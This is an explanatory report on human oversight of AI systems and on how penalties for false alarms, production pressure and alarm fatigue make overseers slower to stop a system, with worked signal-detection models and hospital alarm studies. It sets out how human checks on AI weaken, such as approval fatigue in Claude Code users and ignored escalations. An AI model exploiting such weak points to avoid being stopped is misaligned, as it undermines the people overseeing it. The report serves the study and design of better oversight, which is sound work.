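# Penalties for false alarms and the willingness to stop AI systems

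## What does it mean to stop an AI system, and what counts as a false alarm?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, taxi companies, employers and public agencies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses of AI that the law classes as high-risk. An overseer is anyone whose job includes this. A stop is any act that halts or blocks the system, whether for one decision or altogether.

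A taxi service that pauses loses fares, a factory line that halts loses output, and the person who called the halt may have to explain it. That is harder to do if nothing was wrong, and an overseer who has had to explain one false alarm may wait longer the next time. Researchers have studied this hesitation for decades in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms, and more recently among people who work with AI.

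### The forms a stop can take

The smallest stop blocks a single action. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent: software that carries out a task in many steps, running commands as it goes. In its manual mode it asks the user before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A user who answers no has stopped that one command and nothing else. (An automated filter now does much of this checking. It became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).)

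An override replaces the system's recommendation with a human decision in one case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that searches head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist who disagrees changes the tool's report for that patient, and the tool goes on to the next scan.

Other stops halt the machine itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory robot that helps a person with assembly. The overseer may have to hit a stop button milliseconds before the robot injures someone.

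A pause temporarily takes all or part of a service out of use. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all five areas where they had been available, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Rides on city streets continued, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

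In the most extreme case, a company withdraws a whole model. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government had cited security concerns. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on July 1.

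Different people can make different kinds of stop. A user can refuse a command in a second, while withdrawing Fable 5 took a government order and a company's decision. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which catches individual outputs before they do harm, from slower layers in which developers retrain a system or compliance officers enforce the rules. Escalation connects these layers. An overseer who sees a problem but cannot resolve it passes the case to someone with more authority or knowledge. This does not by itself stop the system, which may keep running while the case waits.

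### Four outcomes

An overseer has to decide whether to stop an AI system before knowing for certain whether anything is wrong. Something may or may not be wrong, and the overseer may or may not stop the system, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Something was wrong | Nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops the system | Justified stop | Needless stop |
| The overseer lets it run | Miss | Correct decision to continue |

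The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. Gaube and colleagues give a similar account, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The overseer's stopping threshold is how probable a fault must seem at that point.

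The bleeding detector shows how easy it is to confuse the labels. If the tool reports a bleed in a healthy brain, a doctor would call that a false positive. But for the radiologist who oversees the tool, the report is a fault, so overriding it is a justified stop and letting it through is a miss. If the tool reports a real bleed and the radiologist overrides it, that is a needless stop. It can do far more harm than wasting time, because a patient with a bleeding brain may go untreated.

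"Needless" describes how things turned out and doesn't mean the person was wrong to stop. They may have had excellent reasons, just as a doctor may rightly order a test that comes back clear. Some cases are never conclusively placed in the table. For example, if an overseer blocks a ranking of job applicants as unfair, colleagues may go on disagreeing about whether anything was wrong with it.

### False warnings and needless stops

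People use "false alarm" to mean either a false warning, which a machine raises when nothing is wrong, or a needless stop, which a person makes when nothing is wrong. Either can happen without the other. For example, a train's camera system might mistake a signpost for a person and sound a warning. If the operator looks at the track and lets the train run, the result is a false warning followed by a correct decision to continue. If the operator brakes, the false warning has led to a needless stop. An operator might also brake needlessly on a hunch, without any warning.

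People learn from false warnings how far to believe the alarm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier experiments often found false alarms more damaging than misses, both to trust in automation and to human performance. It also gives reasons to doubt that this holds everywhere. Most of those experiments used targets that were hard to detect, and one that compared easy misses with easy false alarms found similar effects on trust. On a railway, a false alarm may only cause a delay from unnecessary braking, while a missed person may die.

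A "false alarm" can be a machine's false warning or a person's needless stop, and the two need different remedies. When people stop a system needlessly, they learn the consequences of stopping, such as who complains, who wants a written explanation, and whose bonus depends on the schedule. An engineer can reduce false warnings by retuning a sensor, but that does nothing about a manager who demands to know why the line went down. Forgiving every needless stop, meanwhile, does not make a bad alarm more believable. A "false alarm rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two it counts.

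### What anyone can see afterwards

Waymo paused its San Francisco service twice in one week of November 2026. The reason for the first pause, on November 18, was obvious. Several Waymo cars had failed to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

The second pause began at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the weather arrived. Waymo cited forecasts of severe storms, very high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). We know who paused the service and when, and the downside is obvious, since people could not hail the cars at the start of a holiday week. The benefit is much harder to identify because, with the cars off the road, nobody could see whether they would have got stuck.

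The same imbalance affects stops in general. Any stop, needless or justified, leaves a record of who made it and the losses it caused. But a justified stop also prevents the event that would have shown why it was needed, so afterwards the two can look identical, since in both cases someone halted the system and nothing bad happened.

The imbalance is greater for some kinds of fault than for others. If the streets flood, the flood is evidence that the second pause was justified, though it doesn't prove what the cars would have done. A command that a user rejected can stay on the screen, where a colleague can see which files it would have deleted. A later scan may show whether the radiologist was right to override. The least evidence remains when the danger was a future event in a fast-changing situation, such as a car in traffic.

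A miss is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped. A serious miss is hard to overlook, but it may come late and only once in years of work, and small ones may never be noticed. When an overseer correctly lets a system keep running, nothing unusual happens. A manager who judges overseers by the records will therefore regularly see the downsides of stopping but only occasionally see its benefits.

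### Blame, production pressure and alarm fatigue

Blame influences overseers through what they expect to happen if a stop proves needless. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), observes that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may deter overseers who think they could not explain themselves well. Both points are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The EDPS also describes a case from Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 advisers at public employment offices could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.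 Heavy workloads and poor training also held the advisers back, so the case cannot show how much of their restraint came from blame. Blame can also encourage stops. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations sometimes scapegoat overseers for failures, and an overseer who expects that treatment may fear missing a failure more than making a needless stop.

Production pressure comes from targets, schedules and costs that favour keeping a system running, even if no manager demands it. An overseer with a quota has less time for each case, and every stop reduces the number of cases they complete. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the incomes that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the figures disagreed. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets put the number of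 notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Gaube and colleagues see the same danger wherever productivity targets reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or rarer response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which something really is wrong. If one case in a thousand hides a fault, an overseer who approves everything is right 999 times and learns almost nothing from experience that would correct the habit. Anthropic describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", in users of Claude Code who have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Those prompts are not strictly alarms, since in manual mode the program asks about harmless commands too. An overseer in this state stops the system less often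 because they don't read closely enough to notice the fault, even though they may have plenty of time and no fear of anyone's reaction.

### What effective oversight requires

The current research definition of human oversight came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

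For an overseer to achieve this, four conditions must hold. Sterz and colleagues proposed them in 2024, and Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the seminar, adopted them:

- Causal power: the overseer can really change what the system does, or what follows from it. The stop button that the AI Act mentions belongs here.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to pick an action that would reduce it.
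- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through, which severe lack of sleep or a hopelessly dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users.

Alarm fatigue weakens the second condition and perhaps the third. It is less clear which condition fear of a penalty affects. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to exist, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. A stop that is merely unattractive is still a real option. On that reading, a penalty weakens the fourth condition but not the overseer's causal power, and Sterz and colleagues do put the overseer who avoids overrides for lack of a good explanation under the fourth condition. The EDPS instead places fear of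 a penalty under its version of the third condition, agency. It holds that operators can exercise agency only if they need not fear consequences from their employer for an override.

The difference affects who is responsible for a missed fault. Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. On that view, a frightened overseer who knowingly lets a fault pass would be responsible for it, perhaps jointly with the employer, since their account allows shared responsibility. Under the EDPS's version, responsibility would fall first on the organisation that made overriding the system dangerous for the overseer. Gaube and colleagues, who are more practical, list willingness with authority and skill as part of an overseer's capacity to act, and they include an intervention's financial cost and reputational harm among the factors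 that determine whether it is feasible.

None of these accounts treats frequent stopping as good in itself. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. The most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues' framework requires overseers to correct wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, so that oversight reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

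## How does a penalty for needless stops change the decision?

A penalty for needless stops makes an overseer wait for stronger evidence before stepping in. How much stronger depends on what else the overseer stands to lose. Even a mild reprimand can have a large effect if overseers seldom face consequences for failing to stop a system when they should have.

### The stopping threshold

Let C be the cost of a needless stop and L the cost of a miss, where each is the extra loss compared with the right decision in the same case. Let p be the probability that something is wrong. If the overseer stops the system, the stop proves needless with probability 1 − p, so stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Letting the system run has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

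p > C / (C + L)

The fraction on the right is the stopping threshold. It is 50% if a miss is exactly as bad as a needless stop, and it falls as misses get worse.

Suppose that a needless stop costs an organisation $10,000 in lost output and a miss costs it $990,000. Its threshold for stopping is 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%, so it should want its overseers to stop the system even when they are 98% sure that nothing is wrong.

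The overseer doesn't bear those losses. Suppose a needless stop brings a reprimand, and the overseer rates the reprimand at 3 on a personal scale of unpleasantness and blame for a miss at 12. If only one miss in four is traced to the overseer, the expected unpleasantness of a miss is 12 × ¼ = 3. The overseer's threshold for stopping is then 3 / (3 + 3), or 50%.

This overseer agrees with the organisation that a miss is worse than a needless stop, and considers being blamed for a miss four times as bad as being blamed for a needless stop. Even so, the overseer's threshold for stopping has risen from 1% to 50%. The numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate an ordinary mechanism, in which the overseer bears the consequences of every needless stop while most of the damage from a miss falls on other people.

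### From evidence to a decision

The number of faults each threshold would catch depends on how well the overseer can tell a fault from normal operation, which signal detection theory can model. In the standard version, which Landy sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer reduces all the evidence in a case to one number, which tends to be higher when a signal (here, a fault) is present. Over many cases, the scores of sound cases form a bell curve, and the scores of faulty cases form another of the same width, further to the right.

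Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the overseer is guessing. The example uses a d′ of 2, which Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, call moderate. The curves still overlap, so some sound cases look worse than some faulty ones.

The criterion is the score at which the overseer stops the system. We convert a threshold to a criterion using the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of a score in a faulty case divided by its likelihood in a sound one. If sound cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio of a score x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). With a d′ of 2, that is exp(2x − 2). A score of 1, halfway between the two centres, has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the case is faulty. A score of 2 is about seven times as likely in a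 faulty case as in a sound one.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Stopping pays when those odds exceed C/L, so the overseer should stop when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / base rate × C / L

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 cases include 100 faults and 9,900 sound cases. The first factor is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. For the organisation, C/L is 1/99, so the required likelihood ratio is 1 and the criterion is a score of 1. For the overseer, C/L is 1, so the required ratio is 99. Solving 2x − 2 = ln 99 ≈ 4.60 gives a criterion of about 3.30.

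Under the normal distribution, about 84.1% of faulty cases and 15.9% of sound ones score above 1. Only 9.7% of faulty cases and 0.05% of sound ones score above 3.30.

| | Organisation's threshold (1%) | Overseer's threshold (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for a stop | 1.00 | 3.30 |
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 84 | 10 |
| Misses | 16 | 90 |
| Needless stops, out of 9,900 sound cases | 1,571 | 5 |
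| Cost of needless stops | $15.7 million | $0.05 million |
| Cost of misses | $15.7 million | $89.4 million |
| Total cost | $31.4 million | $89.4 million |

The reprimand nearly triples the organisation's losses. Without an overseer, the 100 faults would cost $99 million, so an overseer who faces the reprimand prevents less than a tenth of the damage.

The 50% threshold is a sensible choice for the overseer. It gives them a private loss of about 285 on their own scale. Following the organisation's threshold would lead to about 1,570 reprimands and raise that loss to roughly 4,760. Never stopping anything would result in a loss of 300, only slightly more than with the 50% threshold.

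Softening the reprimand slightly may make little difference. Halving it, from 3 to 1.5, raises the number of faults the overseer catches from 10 to 17. Cutting it by nine tenths raises that number to 44 and reduces the organisation's losses to about $57 million. To lower the overseer's threshold to 1%, the reprimand would have to shrink to about 0.03, a hundredth of its original size.

### Why good judgement can look bad

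Under the best policy in this example, the overseer makes about 1,655 stops, and about 1,570 of them, or 19 in 20, are needless. A manager who looked only at how the stops turned out would conclude that the overseer has terrible judgement.

Counting all mistakes, misses included, makes things worse because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The organisation's preferred policy is wrong in about 1,587 of the 10,000 cases. The frightened overseer is wrong in only 95, which is 99% accuracy, and someone who never stopped the system would be wrong in 100. Lynn and Barrett warn against judging decisions by accuracy alone. In one of their simulations, a correct answer earned 10 points, a false alarm lost 15 and a miss lost 1. The most accurate criterion was right 84% of the time and earned 7.1 points per decision. A criterion more cautious about raising alarms was right 82% of the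 time but earned 7.5.

The two overseers in the example are equally skilled, since both have a d′ of 2. They differ only in where they set the criterion. Landy shows how to calculate d′ and the criterion from the share of real faults that a person catches and the share of sound cases that the person stops. Both shares are needed, because an overseer with a thousand needless stops might be careful or bad at the job, and a manager cannot tell which without knowing how many faults the overseer missed.

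If an overseer judges probabilities correctly and stops only when the probability of a fault is at least t, then in the long run at least a fraction t of the stops will be justified. With a 1% threshold, up to 99% of stops can therefore be needless. How close the actual share is to that limit depends on the sensitivity and the base rate. The table uses the same organisational costs and 10,000 cases, and gives the best policy for each combination.

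| d′ | Base rate | Faults caught | Needless stops | Share of stops that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 of 100 | 3,055 | 98% |
| 2 | 1% | 84 of 100 | 1,571 | 95% |
| 3 | 1% | 93 of 100 | 661 | 88% |
| 4 | 1% | 98 of 100 | 225 | 70% |
| 5 | 1% | 99 of 100 | 61 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4 of 10 | 155 | 97% |
| 2 | 10% | 986 of 1,000 | 5,210 | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 4,998 of 5,000 | 4,514 | 47% |

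At a base rate of 1%, d′ must exceed about 4.65 before justified stops outnumber needless ones, which requires evidence so clear that the two curves hardly overlap. Even when one case in ten is faulty, if misses are weighted this heavily, the best policy is to stop 62% of all cases, and most of those stops are needless. Needless stops fall below half of all stops only when about half of all cases are faulty. By then the overseer should be stopping nearly everything, and the organisation should probably switch the system off.

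The threshold for stopping also depends on how harmful each error is. If a needless stop is as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 50%, and needless stops should never outnumber justified ones in the long run. The radiologist who overrides the bleeding detector may be close to this position, so a long record of needless overrides would be a good reason to doubt the radiologist's judgement. The same record would be very little reason for doubt when a stop causes a short delay and a miss could kill someone.

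### What overseers learn from their own stops

So far the overseer has known the base rate and the costs. Real overseers have to learn much of this from experience, which can mislead them even if they remember it accurately. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one such distortion the hot stove effect. People abandon an option after bad early experiences, so they never have the later ones that would have shown it was sound, whereas people who overrate an option keep choosing it and soon discover their mistake.

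Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias appears even if people only try the option less often without giving it up. For example, people might each try an option twice, with random payoffs that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Those whose first two payoffs average above zero try it ten more times, and the others try it once more. If everyone then estimates the option's value by averaging all the payoffs they have seen, the average estimate is −0.14, and 59% of people end up with a negative one. Everyone reads their results correctly, but those who start with bad luck collect too little further evidence to outweigh it.

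Ideal Bayesian reasoning does not fully remove the problem. In Denrell's model, Bayesian learners are right on average, but when payoffs are normally distributed, most of them still underestimate an option that they sample more when they like it.

This applies well to stopping an AI system, because the first few stops usually prove needless. An overseer who follows the 1% threshold in the worked example has about a 35% chance that the first twenty stops will all be needless. After twenty reprimands, most people would become choosier. They would then make fewer stops and have fewer chances to see that a stop was justified. Learning about faults they had missed could make them more willing to stop the system, but in the example the person responsible never hears about three in four misses.

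The same mechanism can also produce needless stops. An overseer who loses faith in a system after some early errors, and then blocks its doubtful recommendations, may never learn which of them were good. If a recruiter rejects every unusual candidate an AI tool suggests, there will be no record of how those people would have performed. The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes the overseer sees. Denrell cites experiments on risk-taking and on how people underestimate the trustworthiness of others, and field data on executives. Applying the effect to people who watch machines is an inference from those cases.

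### Waiting for someone else

When several people can stop the same system, a miss ought to be less likely. But if stopping it is a burden to whoever does it, each of them would rather somebody else did. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for the whole group, only volunteers bear the burden, and everybody loses if nobody volunteers.

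Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the solution for n people who choose at the same time. Call the benefit to each person b and the cost of volunteering c, with c smaller than b. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b, but only if at least one of the other n − 1 people acts. In the symmetric equilibrium the two choices are equally good, which happens when each person volunteers with probability:

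1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody volunteers is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the personal penalty for stopping a system is half the benefit. One overseer alone would always act, since the benefit exceeds the penalty. With two overseers, each acts half the time, and in a quarter of cases neither does. With three, each acts 29% of the time, and nobody acts in 35% of cases. With ten, the figures are 7% and 46%. A heavier penalty makes inaction more likely at any group size. If it rises to 80% of the benefit, a team of three fails to act in 72% of cases.

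Experiments support parts of this and contradict others. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play once, in groups of three to about a hundred. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. The higher cost made a clear difference only in groups of three, where 67% of groups had a volunteer at the low cost and 41% at the high one.

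A workplace test contradicted the theory more strongly. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech, then asked whether they would do an extra round to earn their whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% agreed in teams of 3, 30 and 300. Workers who expected a colleague to volunteer were more willing to volunteer, although self-interest should have made them less willing. Team size mattered only in a further experiment, in which the researchers told workers that the task had no purpose beyond the money.

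Overseers' work clearly has such a purpose, so managers may have less reason to worry about large teams than the equilibrium suggests. However, these volunteers gave up only a little time or a few euros, and none risked a reprimand for volunteering when no one was needed. Small teams whose members have a lot to lose by stepping in seem most vulnerable, and formal oversight is often set up that way. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues noted that two officially designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

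### Crying wolf

An employer who thinks overseers stop too rarely could keep the reprimand unchanged and punish misses more harshly. In the worked example, blame for a traced miss would have to rise from 12 to 1,188 to lower the overseer's threshold to 1%. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how such heavy penalties can backfire.

In the model, banks must report transfers they suspect of money laundering to the government, which fines them for failing to report laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. A bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal about each transfer and then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was.

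A transfer with a low signal still has a small chance q of being laundering. If it is, there is a chance I that the government will uncover it without a report and fine the bank F. Not reporting therefore has an expected cost of q × I × F, and if filing a report costs c, the bank files when F is greater than c / (q × I). A bank can never be certain that a transfer is clean, so q is never zero, and a large enough fine will make the bank report everything.

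Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only high signals, about 8% of the reported transfers are laundering, so a report makes the government about eight times as suspicious of a transfer. If the bank reports every transfer, the share falls to 1% and the reports contain no information.

In the model, banks don't monitor when fines are low. When fines are moderate, they monitor and report only what looks suspicious. When fines are high, they report everything, and the chance of prosecuting a launderer falls back to what it was without fines. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the monitoring and reporting cost money.

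The middle range may not exist. If filing is very cheap compared with monitoring, any fine big enough to make a bank monitor will also make it report everything. Takáts's remedy is to charge a fee for each report. The fees could go back to the banking industry as a whole, leaving only the incentive. This is a serious argument for keeping some penalty for needless stops, and the worked example supports it. If the overseer faces no penalty at all for a needless stop, the threshold falls to zero, the overseer stops all 10,000 cases, and the organisation loses $99 million, the same amount it would lose if nobody stopped anything.

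The analogy fits escalation better than stops. A stop button works even if nobody believes the person who pressed it, but an escalated case is useful only if the recipient gives it proper attention. Someone who receives hundreds of defensive escalations may no longer give them that attention, much as hospital staff can come to ignore alarms or users of AI agents can approve requests without reading them.

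Takáts found American figures that fit the theory. Reports of suspicious activity from banks and other deposit-takers rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines climbed steeply. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing". These are national totals, though, and much else changed in American law enforcement after September 11, 2001.

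Evidence from Italy is more detailed, but mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that were not. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the inspection had led to corrective action. High-quality reports increased along with low-quality ones, so the added pressure brought in useful information. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that bankers there probably over-reported, but also inferred that misses had fallen.

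The two findings are compatible, since a bank under pressure can send in more good reports and more useless ones at once. Gara and colleagues test the effect of pressure more directly, because they compare banks before and after inspection, while dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer the trend in misses from their theoretical model. But Gara and colleagues counted any formal action as pressure, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine, so their result doesn't rule out harm from the very large penalties Takáts had in mind. Moderate pressure for vigilance seems to do some good, but nobody has found the point at which it starts to do harm.

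### What the models leave out

People don't set their criteria at the values the formula gives. Landy notes that human observers are poor at choosing a criterion when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as is normal in oversight. In the formula, the effects of base rates and payoffs on the criterion add together, but lecture slides from NYU cite experiments from 2020 in which human behaviour did not show this. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that operators with automated aids move their criterion in the direction an alarm recommends, but not far enough. A real penalty might therefore shift behaviour less than the formula implies, or by a different amount in each person.

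The calculation also treats d′ as fixed. An overseer who fears reprimands might study each case more closely and become better at telling faults from sound cases, which would be a benefit of the penalty. Or the overseer might stop looking, because an unnoticed fault is easier to excuse. Takáts's model includes the effort of monitoring, but the simple threshold does not. The threshold also assumes that the overseer judges how probable a fault is before weighing the costs. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the perceived costs of errors and interventions affect how people interpret the evidence, so an overseer who fears reprimands may sincerely see less to worry about.

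With an alarm, the human and the machine form one system. *Systems with Human Monitors* models the two as detectors that share some noise. It shows that the usual alarm setting, which gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, does not give the best performance once a person has to act on the alarm.

Base rates can also change. In the model of dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, criminals launder less money when reporting better distinguishes the guilty from the innocent, so the banks' criterion partly determines how much crime there is to find. Faults in an AI system could likewise become rarer if its developers fix the ones that overseers report. Each stop would then be worth more than the single accident it prevented.

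The example's largest omission may be uncertainty about L, the cost of a miss, which it treated as a known $990,000. For a rare disaster, the organisation may be unable to say whether L is $1 million or $100 million. With C at $10,000, the threshold is about 1% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Overseers can also wait for more evidence, slow the system down or ask a colleague. When such an option is cheap, it can make sense at probabilities far too low to justify a full shutdown.

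## What do repeated false warnings do to the people who receive them?

People who receive many false warnings often respond to later warnings more slowly or less often. Laboratory experiments show this clearly. The evidence from real workplaces is weaker, and some professionals still respond well to alarms that are frequently wrong.

Most of the workplace evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors track patients' heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A monitor sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects a dangerous rhythm, and a nurse then has to decide whether to leave other work to check on the patient.

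### How many alarms sound, and how many need action

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 alarms that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

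*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a 12-day count at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that averaged 350 alerts per bed per day, with one intensive care unit averaging 771.

News stories and research papers often give a range for the share of alarms that are useless. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients* says that 72% to 99% of alarms are false. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) says that 74% to 99% are not "actionable", meaning that they call for no treatment or special attention. The review's own results extend below that range. On adult wards, 20% to 36% of alarms were actionable, so the share needing no action was as low as 64%. The 74% figure matches the lowest share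 in adult intensive care.

Much of the spread comes from treating "false" and "not actionable" as the same thing. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, classified alarms at a children's hospital both ways. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms reported the patient's condition correctly, but only 12.9% were actionable, so the same alarms could accurately be described as 24% false or 87% not actionable. On a general ward in the same hospital, 38.9% were correct and 1.0% actionable. The choice of definition also helps explain outliers such as a count cited in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, in which only 15.3% of alarms were false.

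The share of false alarms also depends on the mix of alarm types. In the San Francisco data, accuracy ranged from 3.3% for one type of slow heart rhythm to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*. Researchers must also decide how to classify alarms that staff set off by moving a patient or a sensor. Fernandes and colleagues describe a week-long count of 2,176 alarms in which staff caused 26%, another 68% were false, and about 5% led to a change in treatment.

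A study can also go wrong by counting an alarm as actionable only if somebody acted on it. An emergency that everyone ignored would then be counted as an alarm that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by filming the rooms and also counting alarms as actionable when staff should have stepped in but did not.

Alarm limits may be right even when a high share of alarms are useless, since missing a real emergency can be far worse than a wasted trip to the bedside. But many hospital alarms don't make patients any safer. Drew and colleagues note that a patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm, and that the alarm then sounds until somebody silences it.

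### Timing nurses on video

In 2010 a patient at a well-known American medical centre died after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators said alarm fatigue had contributed. One death cannot show whether earlier false warnings had dulled the nurses' attention or the nurses were just busy. To find out, researchers would have to time many responses and compare those that followed many useless alarms with those that followed few.

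In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours. The comparison covered 647 alarms.

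| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Model's estimate of response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
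| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed across the whole distribution. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more useless alarms, the typical response there was slightly quicker, but a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

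Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was, and the noisiest group in intensive care contributed only 27 alarms. A nurse may also have had good reason to wait. If a child's monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours, the nurse has probably looked in recently and may know that the child keeps kicking off a sensor. The message on the nurse's phone was little help, because it contained only the room number and the word "monitor".

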